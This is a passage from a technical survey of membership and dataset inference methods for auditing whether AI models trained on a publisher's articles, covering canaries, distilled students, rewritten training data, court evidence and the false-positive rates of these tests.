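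Testers instead run the test on other documents that the suspect model can't have seen. This measures how often the test wrongly flags those documents, not how often it would wrongly flag an innocent model on the disputed one. Suppose that, through the luck of training, half of all innocent models predict the disputed article well but predict every other unseen article poorly. Checking the other articles would give a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the accused developer would be 50%.

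More careful comparisons have other problems. Articles from just before and after the developer's cutoff date are similar in style, but the stated date may be wrong, and the developer may have crawled the newspaper a year earlier. A published article could be compared with its unpublished draft, but the final version is usually more polished. Publication also changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" in it, because Wikipedia mentions him so often.

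*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) reports that the tests it examined often flagged unseen examples that closely resembled a training example. It argues that an accused developer could demonstrate these false positives to a judge to discredit the auditor.

Zhang and colleagues seem right about proof. A suspicious score can still justify asking for documents, but its error rate is unknown. Forcing the developer to hand over its corpus would not make the test useful, because the publisher could then search the corpus for its articles.

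Plaintiffs usually bring stronger evidence, such as long passages that the model reproduces word for word. These are very unlikely to occur by chance, although a famous passage may have reached the model through quotations. But few documents offer such evidence. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 correctly flagged documents in a realistic number of attempts. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

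### Choosing at random beforehand

Randomisation gets around the need for an innocent model. Before publishing an article, the publisher draws a random nine-digit number and hides it in the page. Such a planted string is called a canary. Later, the publisher measures the suspect's loss on the real number and on 9,999 others drawn in the same way, and ranks all 10,000 from lowest to highest. If the real number is among the lowest ten, the probability of a false positive is at most 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. For a set X of candidates and a cutoff rank k, Zhang and colleagues prove

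FPR ≤ k / |X|

The proof is that, for any model, only k strings can rank in the top k, and if the model has never been exposed to the publisher's random draw, the real string is no more likely to be among them than any other. The publisher doesn't need shadow models or knowledge of the corpus. The test requires only that the draw was truly random and that the string did not influence other text on the web, which is why a meaningless string works better than a memorable one. Watermarked text can give a similar guarantee.

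*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) also argues for using canaries in court, because the owner controls the signal and can formally set the false-positive rate.

The guarantee limits only false accusations, so a test can satisfy it and still miss nearly every model that trained on the document. If a canary appears once in trillions of training tokens, its trace in the model fades as any other text's does. The publisher could repeat one string across many articles, but a crawler may discard strings that have no context. A new canary also can't help detect the use of articles that developers have already collected.

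For older data, *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) substitutes random strings that people publish for ordinary reasons, such as shortened web links, cryptocurrency addresses and the hashes (digital fingerprints) of computer files. Because the rule that generates these strings is public, the tester can create any number of equally plausible ones that were never published and compare the suspect model's responses to the two sets. Rossi and colleagues used this method to test whole collections of documents on the Pythia and OLMo models, whose training data are public, and identified the collections used in training with no false positives.

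The method suits code repositories and technical forums much better than newspapers, which seldom print file hashes. It also works only if the string is rare. The hash of a popular software release may appear on hundreds of sites, and a model that recognises it could have learned it from any of them.

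## Does membership inference survive a teacher or a rewrite?

Membership inference is often weak even when a developer trains a model on the exact text of a publisher's articles. It should be weaker still when the developer trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, because the student never sees the articles, though it may still be possible to test the student for them.

Some proposals for protecting private data assume that a student model won't reveal the data its teacher was trained on. For example, a hospital could train a teacher on patient records, have it label harmless data, and release only the student trained on those labels. Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption in 2023 and found that the protection is uneven.

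### A parrot the student never saw

LiRA, a membership inference test that relies on shadow models, has two versions for distilled models. In the simpler one, Transfer LiRA, the tester trains only shadow teachers and judges the student as though it were one of them. This works to the extent that the student imitates its teacher. In End-to-End LiRA, the tester trains shadow teachers, distils each one into a shadow student, and compares the suspect with those students. This requires the student's training set, because the shadow teachers have to label the same data.

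The experiments covered small photographs (CIFAR-10), Wikipedia text (WikiText103), shopping records (Purchase100) and hospital records (Texas100), with separate examples for teacher and student. The models were tiny by current standards. The Wikipedia model had four layers, and the shopping and hospital models each had one hidden layer. The photograph experiments could therefore use thousands of models in less than a week on one GPU.

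On average, the tests did worse on students than on teachers, but the drop varied widely between examples. Jagielski and colleagues measured how often the test correctly guessed each example's membership from the teacher and from the student. For 5% of examples, distillation lowered that accuracy by less than 8 percentage points on photographs, 5 on shopping records and 4 on hospital records. Examples that were easy to detect in the teacher also tended to stay easy to detect in the student. This is bad for privacy, because a hospital has to worry about its most exposed patient, but it is somewhat reassuring for a publisher, which needs only some of its articles to remain detectable.

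Evidence of membership can pass through a teacher. In one experiment, some teachers trained on a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird", and others did not. A tester guessed with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had trained on the photograph, using only predictions for ten other pictures, all from the student's training set. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had red colours similar to the parrot's, and teachers that had trained on the parrot gave them a slightly higher probability of being birds.

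To find such clues, the tester measures how far the prediction for each of the student's pictures shifts, on average, between shadow teachers that saw the parrot and those that did not. The tester keeps the ten pictures whose predictions shift most, looks at the score for "bird" whatever the picture shows, and multiplies the likelihood ratios. The method did no better than guessing until these refinements were added, when it caught 0.1% of the teacher's photographs at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. That is ten times the rate of random flagging but only one photograph in a thousand, so the parrot was an unusually clear case.

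Oddly, tests on the student worked better than this test on the labels the student learned from. The data processing inequality allows this because it limits only the best possible test, which the label test evidently was not. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student fills in the gaps between the labelled examples, which makes the information easier to extract.

The label test also improved when they put back near-duplicate photographs they had removed at the start, which gave the student's set close copies of some of the teacher's pictures. This probably matters for news, where several papers cover the same council meeting. If the developer asks the teacher to continue a rival's report of that meeting, the answers may reveal more about the publisher's version than answers about algebra would.

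A developer might also train the student on the publisher's articles, using them as prompts for a teacher that never trained on them. In tests on photographs, distillation gave the student's own training examples little protection. Even a tester who had to train a stand-in for the unknown teacher identified up to 1% of them at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

The publisher could not run most of these tests, since it doesn't know what the developer asked the teacher. Transfer LiRA requires less, but it still needs shadow teachers that resemble the real one.

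### Language models as students

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on larger language models. They fine-tuned teachers of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 5,500 instructions and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks, then distilled the teachers into smaller students using 5,500 other records from the same collection. Most of the seven membership tests had an AUC above 0.9 on the teachers. On the students, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the distillation method. The students also reproduced word for word about 11% of the training examples their teachers had memorised.

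Membership tests worked better on creative writing and open questions, while verbatim reproduction was more common for classification and for questions about a supplied passage. A publisher that uses only one of these checks could miss a student model that the other would flag.

These conditions favoured the tester. Fine-tuning on a few thousand records leaves a strong trace, and the test that reached 0.83 used the teacher's pretrained version as its reference model, so the tester had to know which model the teacher was fine-tuned from. All six distillation methods also trained the student on the teacher's probabilities. In the experiment with an arbitrary mathematical function, probabilities transferred knowledge that sampled text did not, so a student trained only on a closed model's written answers may well reveal less about the teacher's training data.

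In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) instead tested 12 teacher-student pairs that other developers had released, including Llama 3.1 8B with three smaller models and Gemma 2 27B with three others. They knew which data the teachers had trained on and used up to three tests per pair, all based on token probabilities. The tests' accuracy did not differ consistently between teachers and students. Only 10 differences were statistically significant, and in 7 of those the test did worse on the teacher. On every Llama pair, accuracy was between 0.49 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing.

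The paper nevertheless concludes that students expose their members more than teachers do. Its main evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B and its 3-billion-parameter student. Whenever the test gave different results for the two models, it flagged the document on the student but not on the teacher. A looser cutoff for the student would produce the same pattern, and Cui and colleagues chose their cutoffs at random.

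The study's results on older models have another problem. On one BERT student, the loss test had an accuracy of 0.059, which means it separated the two sets almost perfectly but labeled them backwards. The training texts were books and the comparison texts came from an instruction dataset published in 2024, so the test was probably distinguishing books from instructions. Some students had also trained directly on the teacher's data. The study therefore provides little evidence about laundering, although its Llama results agree with the near-chance results other researchers have found for pretrained models.

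### Answers that the student wrote itself

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own writing instead of the teacher's, and the teacher supplies the probabilities that the student should have given each word. In some recent versions, the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student does not. A developer could have the student answer questions about local politics and include the publisher's article only in the teacher's input. The article would then influence the student without ever being part of the student's input.

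In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a student can be used to identify the records its teacher was trained on. They trained 15 students, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on mathematics, medical questions and programming. On one mathematics student, the plain loss test on the reference answers reached an AUC of only 0.516, because its training had never directly raised the probability of those answers.

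Their own test looks at what the student writes now. The tester gives the student a question together with its reference answer and samples eight new answers. It then hides the reference answer and records the probability that the student assigns to each token it wrote. Eight reference students, which went through the same training on other records, score the same tokens. For each token, the tester computes

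d = log p(suspect) − highest log p among the reference students

A positive gap d means that the suspect assigned the token a higher probability than any reference student did. In the mathematics example, only 7% of tokens had a positive gap, but about 83% of the largest gaps came from records that the developer had used, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The record's score is the average gap, with negative gaps counted at a small fraction of their size.

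The new test's AUC averaged 0.875 over the 15 students. The best earlier test for each student averaged 0.614, or 0.826 when Lu and colleagues ran the earlier tests on the same freshly written answers. Most of the gain therefore comes from examining the student's own text. At a 1% false-positive rate, the new test identified between 21% and 74% of the records used, depending on the student.

Without token probabilities, a tester can only check whether the student's most likely next token matches the one it wrote earlier. That version of the test still reached AUCs of 0.66–0.85. When Lu and colleagues trained one of the Qwen students with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, the main test's AUC fell from 0.85–0.97 to 0.65–0.79.

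The study tested for records that the teacher was given during distillation, not for data that the teacher had trained on earlier, which is the more common worry. The tester also knew the exact question and reference answer, the base model, the teacher and the training settings. Using one reference student instead of eight lowered the average AUC by 0.15. When the reference students for mathematics trained on problems from a different collection, the AUC fell from 0.83–0.93 to 0.72–0.88. It would presumably fall further for an outsider who also had to guess the developer's questions.

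### Image generators and whole collections

Image generators are a cleaner test case because developers routinely distil them. A diffusion model slowly turns noise into a picture over many steps, so a developer may train a student to produce the teacher's pictures in one step and release only the student. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, trained teachers on half of each of three picture collections and built students from 100,000 generated pictures per teacher. Three tests that judge one picture at a time worked on the teachers but fell to near chance on the students, even after being adjusted to suit them.

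Li and colleagues then compared whole sets of pictures. They measured the distance between two sets, X and Y, with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

Here k is a similarity score for two pictures, x and x′ are random pictures from X, and y and y′ are random pictures from Y. The distance is near zero when pictures are as similar across the two sets as within them. The tester repeatedly draws samples from the disputed collection and from held-out pictures, and counts how often the disputed sample is closer to the student's output. If the student did not learn from the disputed collection, this should happen about half the time.

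This method was right almost every time when the teacher had trained on the whole disputed collection, and about 92% of the time when the teacher had trained on only 30% of it. With 600 disputed pictures, the smallest set tested, accuracy fell to 83%. The method isn't useful for testing a single picture. It also assumes that the tester has the student's weights and held-out pictures from the same source as the disputed ones. In the experiment, the held-out pictures were the other half of each collection.

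The near-chance results for single images are compatible with the findings of "Students Parrot Their Teachers" (Jagielski et al.). None of the three image tests trained shadow copies of the distillation process, and "Students Parrot Their Teachers" also found that a simple threshold test did much worse than a calibrated one. How much a tester can learn about single examples from a student seems to depend heavily on whether the tester can reproduce the steps used to train that student.

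### After a rewrite

Membership tests mostly rely on wording, which a rewriter changes. In a 2026 experiment by Li and colleagues, a rewriter turned Wikipedia articles into lyrics, and the loss test's AUC fell from perfect almost to chance. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test caught every training text before the rewrite and 4% afterwards, slightly fewer than random flagging would catch. The best of the five tests after the rewrite, which used a reference model, reached an AUC of 0.603 and caught 10%.

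The perfect score beforehand reflects an easy set-up. The developer in this experiment used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model on 100 texts for 30 passes, and few real models are trained on a document that many times.

Other rewrites hid less. Li and colleagues tried 23 styles of rewriting with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The five tests' average AUC on the original texts ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 across styles.

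The proposed remedy, Synthesis Data Reversion, tries to guess the rewriting style and query the suspect model with similar rewrites. The tester needs the original articles, some held-out articles, token probabilities from the suspect model, and a helper language model.

1. The tester starts from a list of 23 kinds of text, such as news reports, recipes, interviews and lyrics. For each kind, the helper writes a rewriting instruction, applies it to a few articles, and condenses the opening sentences into a template. The lyrical one begins "In the heart of", followed by an abstract subject.
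2. The helper recasts the first sentences of several articles to fit each template. The tester gives these openings to the suspect model and measures how confidently it continues them, as the average probability of its top choice for each token. The five most confident styles go through to the next step.
3. For each of the five, the helper rewrites all the articles, both the publisher's and the held-out ones. The tester runs an ordinary membership test on the rewrites and keeps the style that separates the two sets best.
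4. The helper then adds detail. It rewrites an article, and the suspect model continues from the rewrite's first sentence. If the continuation has denser imagery than the rewrite, for instance, the helper might add a request for vivid imagery to the instruction.
5. The tester adopts the new instruction only if it separates the two sets better than the old one, and goes back to step 4, ten times by default.

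The search often ends with a different instruction from the developer's. For texts the developer had turned into stories, it ended with a list of frequently asked questions, but queries in that format still raised the average AUC from 0.646 to 0.735. On the lyrics, where the search found the right style, the average AUC rose from 0.540 to 0.692.

The gains for the loss test on Pythia were as follows. The second group of styles came from outside the search's list.

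| Developer's rewriting style | Measure | Querying with originals | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 styles on the list | AUC | 0.637 | 0.766 |
| | TPR at 5% FPR | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 4.7% | 11.2% |
| 10 other styles | AUC | 0.627 | 0.755 |
| | TPR at 5% FPR | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 0.0% | 6.9% |

The search can work even if the tester doesn't know which model the developer used to rewrite the texts. When GPT-4o had done the rewriting, searching with Claude or DeepSeek worked about as well as searching with GPT-4o. The search also helped when the developer had rewritten only half of the texts and used the rest unchanged. On sentences that people had made more polite by hand, it raised the AUC of the loss test from 0.687 to 0.751 but lowered that of another test from 0.649 to 0.566. On Hacker News posts, it raised the share of training texts that the loss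 test caught at a 5% false-positive rate only from 6.3% to 8.7%. A search cost between about $7 and $39 in GPT-4o queries and took between 2 and 13 hours, depending on the number of rounds.

These are useful gains, but the search misses most training texts even at a 5% false-positive rate. Li and colleagues propose that the tester should conclude that no laundering took place if no instruction improves the separation. The test misses too many laundered texts to justify that conclusion. The developer may also have used a style that the list doesn't cover, or a mixture of many styles, though the search did improve the results for three blends of two styles.

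Even if the helper reproduced the developer's rewrites exactly, the publisher could detect the training only as well as if the developer had trained on the articles word for word. Detection would work very well on a model fine-tuned for 30 passes over 100 texts, but on a large pretrained model, any test the publisher could afford would do little better than guessing.

### Can the search accuse an innocent developer?

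Synthesis Data Reversion searches for the instruction that best separates the publisher's articles from the held-out ones, then reports how well that instruction separates the same articles. This could produce false positives, because even if the developer never used the archive, some instruction will separate the two sets slightly better than others by chance.

A rough calculation shows how often the search could flag an innocent model by chance. With 100 articles in each set, an innocent model's AUC for a single instruction varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.04, so it exceeds 0.567 about 5% of the time. The search tries roughly 15 instructions (five styles and ten revisions). If their results were independent, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.567 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. They are not independent, because the helper rewrites the same articles each time, so the true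 rate probably lies between 5% and 54%. The average AUCs in the table are too high to be explained by this kind of luck, but an AUC of 0.60 in a real dispute might be.

As a control, Li and colleagues applied the search to a Pythia model that had trained on neither the articles nor any rewrite of them, using four membership tests and two collections of text. All eight AUCs after the search were between 0.44 and 0.50, so the search did not produce false evidence of membership. These AUCs are a little lower than one would expect from a procedure that keeps the best of several noisy scores. This is probably because the scores for different instructions rise and fall together, which would leave little random variation between them for the search to exploit.

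This evidence is reassuring but limited. The four tests used the same articles, so the eight results amount to about two independent checks. Supporting a claimed false-positive rate of 1% would require hundreds of innocent cases, and the paper reports neither p-values nor true-positive rates for the control.

A tester could remove the bias by searching on half of the articles and testing once on the other half, though this would reduce the sample size. Alternatively, the tester could randomly shuffle the "published" and "held out" labels, repeat the entire search, and count how often a shuffled search does as well as the real one. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value would be 0.01, and at the default cost of about $10 per search, the shuffled searches would cost about $1,000.

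Neither fix helps if the two sets differ for a reason unrelated to training. In the experiments, the held-out and disputed texts came from the same benchmark and were assigned to the two sets at random. If a publisher's held-out articles are newer than the disputed ones, the search will favour any instruction that brings out the difference in date. This could happen in both halves of a split sample, and the shuffled searches would not reveal it. Articles that the publisher wrote in the same period but never published would make a better held-out set, if it has enough of them.

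### What a court could do with the score

Ertan and colleagues ask whether membership inference could serve as evidence when the accused may have rewritten the training data. In their hypothetical dispute, a prosecutor has a suspect text and can query the model and see its token probabilities. The accused controls the training data. A judge, who sees neither the data nor the training process, must set a cutoff above which a membership score counts as proof. Ertan and colleagues argue that the score is reliable only if it stays nearly the same when someone rewrites the text without changing its meaning, because otherwise the verdict depends on wording the accused was free to choose.

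They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, for three passes over texts from five collections. One version trained on the originals, another on a light rewrite, and a third on a heavier rewrite that lost some of the content. The tester queried each version with the original texts. These are the averages over eight membership tests for the Wikipedia texts, with LoRA fine-tuning.

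| The model trained on | Average AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.68 | 6% |
| Lighter rewrite | 0.60 | 3% |
| Heavier rewrite | 0.53 | 2% |

The other four collections gave similar results. The score of the strongest test, which compares the suspect model with a reference model, fell from 0.903 to 0.752 and 0.572 on Wikipedia.

In the first row, the loss test reached only 0.658 on unaltered Wikipedia texts, although it scored a perfect 1.000 in the lyrics experiment before any rewriting. Both experiments used LoRA, but the lyrics model went through 100 texts 30 times, while the Wikipedia model trained for three passes. An auditor would not get a score as high as in the lyrics experiment on most real models, laundered or not.

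A flag on one Wikipedia text is about six times as likely if the model trained on that text as if it did not (the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate). This ratio falls to about three after the lighter rewrite and about two after the heavier one. If a judge began with even odds, a single flag would raise the probability of use to 86%, 75% and 67% respectively, which would not be enough to settle a case on its own.

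Full fine-tuning left a much stronger signal, with AUCs of about 0.7 to 0.8 even after rewriting. Ertan and colleagues do not think this makes the method reliable, because rewriting shifts the scores enough to make any fixed cutoff unstable. Their argument is stronger for missed cases than for false accusations. A judge would set the cutoff from texts that the model never saw, and rewriting the disputed articles does not directly change the scores of those texts. But a developer can push the disputed articles' scores below the cutoff by rewriting them. A low score therefore can't clear a developer, and the strength of a high score as evidence depends on how well its false-positive rate is estimated.

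Rewriting the training data appears to do little harm to the quality of a fine-tuned model's answers. Language-model judges scored the answers at 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 after the lighter rewrite and 49.1 after the heavier one. But the base model scored 47.8 before fine-tuning, so training on the originals improved the answers by less than two points. With such a small gain, the scores are weak evidence of how much of the content any of the models absorbed.

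Ertan and colleagues suggest that a future tester could write many paraphrases of a suspect text and pool the scores. Synthesis Data Reversion is already close to this. Another option is to change what counts as a member. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes a test that incentivises a model to reconstruct its own training data. It evaluates the test under a strict definition, which counts only verbatim inclusion, and a soft one, which also counts paraphrases and other equivalent versions. The soft definition fits the publisher's complaint much better, but it makes the source harder to identify, because a paraphrase of the publisher's report may be just as close to a rival's report.

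## Can dataset inference trace a whole corpus?

The publisher with 200,000 articles doesn't need to prove that the developer used any particular one of them. Dataset inference therefore pools the membership scores of many articles and checks whether the archive as a whole scores differently from similar text that the model never trained on.

Suppose that training on an article lowers the model's loss on it by 0.02 on average, while losses vary between articles with a standard deviation of 0.2. A test of one article then has an AUC of about 0.53. The publisher instead takes n articles from the archive and n held-out ones and compares the average losses with a t-test:

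t = (average held-out loss − average archive loss) / (s · √(2/n))

Here s is the standard deviation. The denominator is the standard error, which is how much the difference between the averages would typically vary by chance. It shrinks as n grows, while the 0.02 stays the same.

| Articles in each set | Standard error | Expected t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 2.2 | 0.013 |
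| 5,000 | 0.004 | 5.0 | 0.0000003 |

A signal half as strong requires four times as many articles.

The table would look the same if the developer had never used the archive and the held-out articles were 0.02 harder to predict for some other reason, such as unfamiliar names in newer stories. Pooling magnifies that difference as much as it magnifies a trace of training, and this causes most of the problems with dataset inference.

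### A test for stolen models

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot designed the method in *Dataset Inference* (2021) for a company that suspects a rival of copying its image classifier. They reasoned that every copy, however the rival made it, must contain some information about the company's private training images.

The theory behind dataset inference starts with a very simple classifier, trained on 50,000 examples with 900 input features that are pure noise. Training adds a little of each example's noise to the weights, so the classifier ends up slightly more confident about its training examples. For any one example, the noise from the other 49,999 almost hides this difference, and a membership test is right only about 53% of the time. A test that averages the difference over all 50,000 examples is wrong about once in 10²⁶ tries.

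Real classifiers need a more practical measure of confidence. A classifier in effect divides all possible pictures into regions, one for each label, and training tends to push their boundaries away from the training pictures. The test has three steps.

1. The company measures how far a picture lies from the boundaries. With the weights, it can search for the smallest change that produces each other label. With black-box access, it adds random noise in small steps until the label changes, and repeats this in 30 random directions. This version is called Blind Walk.
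2. It does this on its own model, for private training pictures and for public ones, and trains a small neural network to tell the two kinds apart from the distances. This network is the confidence regressor.
3. It measures the distances on the suspect model, scores them with the regressor, and runs a t-test on the scores. The verdict is either "stolen" or "inconclusive".

Copies trained directly on the private pictures, or started from the company's weights, were easy to detect. With only ten private pictures, Blind Walk gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 10⁻¹⁰ for a different kind of network trained from scratch on the stolen pictures.

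The distilled and extracted copies are closer to laundering, and the evidence against them was weaker. These are the Blind Walk p-values, again with ten pictures.

| How the rival built its model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the company's private pictures | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Copying the model's probabilities on outside pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
| Copying only its labels on outside pictures | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹ |
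| Distillation on artificial pictures | 10⁻² | 10⁻² |
| No copying (control) | 0.68 | 1 |

In the middle three rows, the student never trained on a private picture. The test was inconclusive for two of those rows on CIFAR-100, although about 40 pictures brought the error rate down to 1% when the rival had copied probabilities. So a trace of an image dataset can pass through a teacher, even when the student trains only on synthetic data. But these rivals were trying to copy the whole classifier, and the outside pictures were the 500,000 in a large collection that most resembled CIFAR-10. More of the private data therefore probably got through than in a typical case of laundering.

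*Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022) extends the method to encoders, which turn an input into a list of numbers instead of a label. Stolen encoders, like the originals, represented the owner's training data differently from test data.

### The model next door

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that the control was too easy because the independent model had trained on the same public pictures that the test used for comparison. This made the comparison pictures look like training data, so an accusation was less likely.

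They built a fairer control by splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures at random and training one model on each half. The owner of one half then tested the other model, which had been trained on none of the owner's pictures. With ten pictures, the test wrongly flagged that model with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, and revealing more pictures lowered the p-value further. On CIFAR-100, the p-value was about 10⁻². Training the regressor on more varied data didn't help, and neither did making it larger.

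The accused model had trained on neither the owner's pictures nor the comparison pictures, so a clean membership test would have found no difference between them. Szyller and colleagues argue that models trained on the same kind of data learn similar decision boundaries, and the regressor can't distinguish that similarity from theft.

They also found that the near-certainty of the simple theory depends on revealing most of the private data. If the owner reveals k of m training examples, and the inputs have D noise features, the false-positive rate is about

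1 − Φ(√(kD) / (2√(2m)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve falls below z. With the 900 features and 50,000 examples from before, revealing ten gives a false-positive rate of 44%.

The test can also miss real theft. One way of training on the stolen images raised the p-value on CIFAR-10 from about 10⁻²¹ to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by six points.

False accusations are a bigger concern with laundered data, because synthetic data makes it more likely that innocent companies have similar data. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy artificial regional financial data from the same vendor. Developers who query the same popular chatbot are in a similar position. Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference is suitable only for an owner whose data is unlike anyone else's. A local newspaper might meet that condition, but a national one probably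 wouldn't.

The original researchers gave feedback on this paper. Two of them later helped write the language-model version, which is the closest thing to an answer and checks for the same error under stricter conditions.

### Pooling on language models

A language model has no convenient boundaries between labels, so *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) combines 52 membership scores, many of them close variants of one another. No single score works on every kind of text. For example, a score that compares a passage with slightly altered copies was useful on a general web crawl but not on another web collection, where the plain loss did better.

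The tester splits both the suspect text and the held-out text into two parts. They fit a linear regression on one part to learn how much weight to give each score, then run the t-test on the other, so no passage is used for both.

Maini and colleagues tested dataset inference on the Pythia models, whose public training set, the Pile, has 20 subsets ranging from legal opinions to chat logs. With 1,000 passages, the p-value for the largest model was below 0.1 on every subset, and often around 10⁻³⁰. When they compared two halves of the held-out text, the p-value stayed above 0.1 every time. Since the Pythia models had trained on the same kind of text as the held-out text, this is a reasonable check on Szyller and colleagues' objection.

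However, this check is weaker than it looks because the halves had only 500 passages each, and a smaller sample is less likely to reveal a spurious difference. A threshold of 0.1 would also flag one innocent developer in ten, even if the test's assumptions held.

Some of the 52 scores rely on reference models that supposedly never trained on general web data. These include Phi-1.5 and the TinyStories models, which trained on text written by GPT models. That assumption would be shaky in a laundering dispute, because the GPT models themselves trained on web data. Any trace of that data passed on through their text would make the test slightly less sensitive.

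Finding matching held-out data is a much bigger problem. The data must come from the same distribution as the suspect text, so that the two differ only in whether the model trained on them, and it must stay private. Maini and colleagues suggest using unpublished drafts, but drafts differ from the published versions in other ways too. Few publishers set aside a random sample of finished articles in case of a lawsuit, and once a publisher discloses its sample, developers can train on it.

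A court would care how probable so large a difference is if the developer is innocent. Without a perfect match between the two sets, the p-value doesn't measure this. It is the probability of so large a difference if both sets were equally predictable to the model. Zhang and colleagues' objection about single documents, that nobody can train the model an innocent developer would have produced, therefore applies to whole archives too.

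### Writing the missing held-out set

Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, showed how closely the suspect and held-out sets must match for the 2024 test to work. They collected 1,400 posts by one blogger, shuffled them, and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450. They then ran the test with some of the unused posts as the suspect set and others as the held-out set. It gave a false positive every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less, even though both sets had the same author and general subject and were split at random.

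The likely reason is that they took 5 to 25 passages from each post. Passages from one post share a topic, so they are not independent evidence, but the t-test treats them as if they were. If scores within a post have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 passages taken 25 per post carry only as much information as about 290 independent ones. The publisher would make the same mistake if it cut 40 long articles into 1,000 pieces.

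Zhao and colleagues avoid needing spare articles by generating the held-out set.

1. The tester cuts the suspect text into passages of at most 64 tokens, shuffles them, and fine-tunes a generator model on some of them.
2. The tester cuts each remaining passage in half and has the generator continue the first half. The real second halves become the suspect set and the generated ones the held-out set.
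3. A small classifier learns to tell real second halves from generated ones using only the text. This measures how badly the two sets match.
4. Another classifier does the same job but also receives the suspect model's membership scores.
5. A t-test checks whether the classifier with membership scores separates the pairs better than the text-only one. The tester counts only this improvement as evidence of training.

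The generation method strongly affects how easily a classifier can tell real from generated text. Paraphrasing the passages with GPT-4 gave an AUC of 0.99, partly because GPT-4 overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover", while the continuation method gave 0.52. The remaining mismatch still invalidated the older test, which gave p-values below 0.001 whether or not the model had trained on the text.

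The full method gave the right answer on the blog, with a p-value of 0.01 for posts used in training and 0.13 for the others. At a threshold of 0.05, it was also right on 16 subsets of the Pile, tested on a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. A threshold of 0.01 would have missed Wikipedia, at 0.04, and a collection of medical grant summaries, at 0.02. The paper reports that every p-value for unused data was above 0.1, but its results include 0.06, 0.07 (twice) and 0.09. The 16 tests on unused data produced no false positives, but the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 17%.

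This calibration can correct only for differences that the text-only classifier can detect. Suppose a real passage ends by saying that the mayor resigned over an audit, while the generated ending says he resigned over a land sale, and both are in perfect newspaper style. A large model trained on a rival paper's report of the audit would still assign the real ending a higher probability, and the calibrated test could wrongly indicate that the model was trained on the publisher's article. This problem did not appear in these experiments, but they used small models with little knowledge of the world, and a frontier model would be a much harder test.

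### Comparing the suspect with trained copies

The language-model tests described so far need token probabilities. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, need only written answers from the suspect model, and no held-out set. They start with five open models that never trained on the disputed dataset and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They keep the questions on which every copy moved much closer to the dataset's own answer, then check whether the suspect answers those questions more like the copies or more like the untouched models. If the suspect resembles the copies on most of the questions, they conclude that it used the dataset.

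This works because some answers are oddly specific. After fine-tuning on a public set of instructions from the software company Databricks, GPT-3.5 defined a verb using the same examples as the dataset: swimming, hiking, biking, roller skating and skydiving. It also repeated the dataset's remark that a dog can go on a bike ride with a human.

On four instruction datasets, the method correctly classified all 80 models that had used the dataset and all 80 that had not. Zhou and colleagues then ran a version of Szyller and colleagues' experiment, in which they split each dataset, tested for use of one half, and trained the innocent models on the other. The test wrongly flagged none of the 20 innocent models on two of the datasets, 2 of 20 on the third, and 3 of 20 on the fourth. Adding more varied reference models reduced these false positives. Detection failed when a developer trained on less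 than half of the dataset.

The method suits collections of questions and answers better than newspaper articles, and its majority rule gives no p-value. But it is relevant to synthetic data, because two of the datasets, Alpaca and SlimOrca, consist of answers written by OpenAI's models.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for developers who suspect that someone has built on their model. It also needs no held-out text. Language models remember later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, so the test checks whether the suspect model's losses correlate with the order of the developer's training data. Developers usually shuffle their data before training, which makes the order random, much like a canary. An independent model's losses can then correlate with the order only by chance, so the false-positive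 rate is exact.

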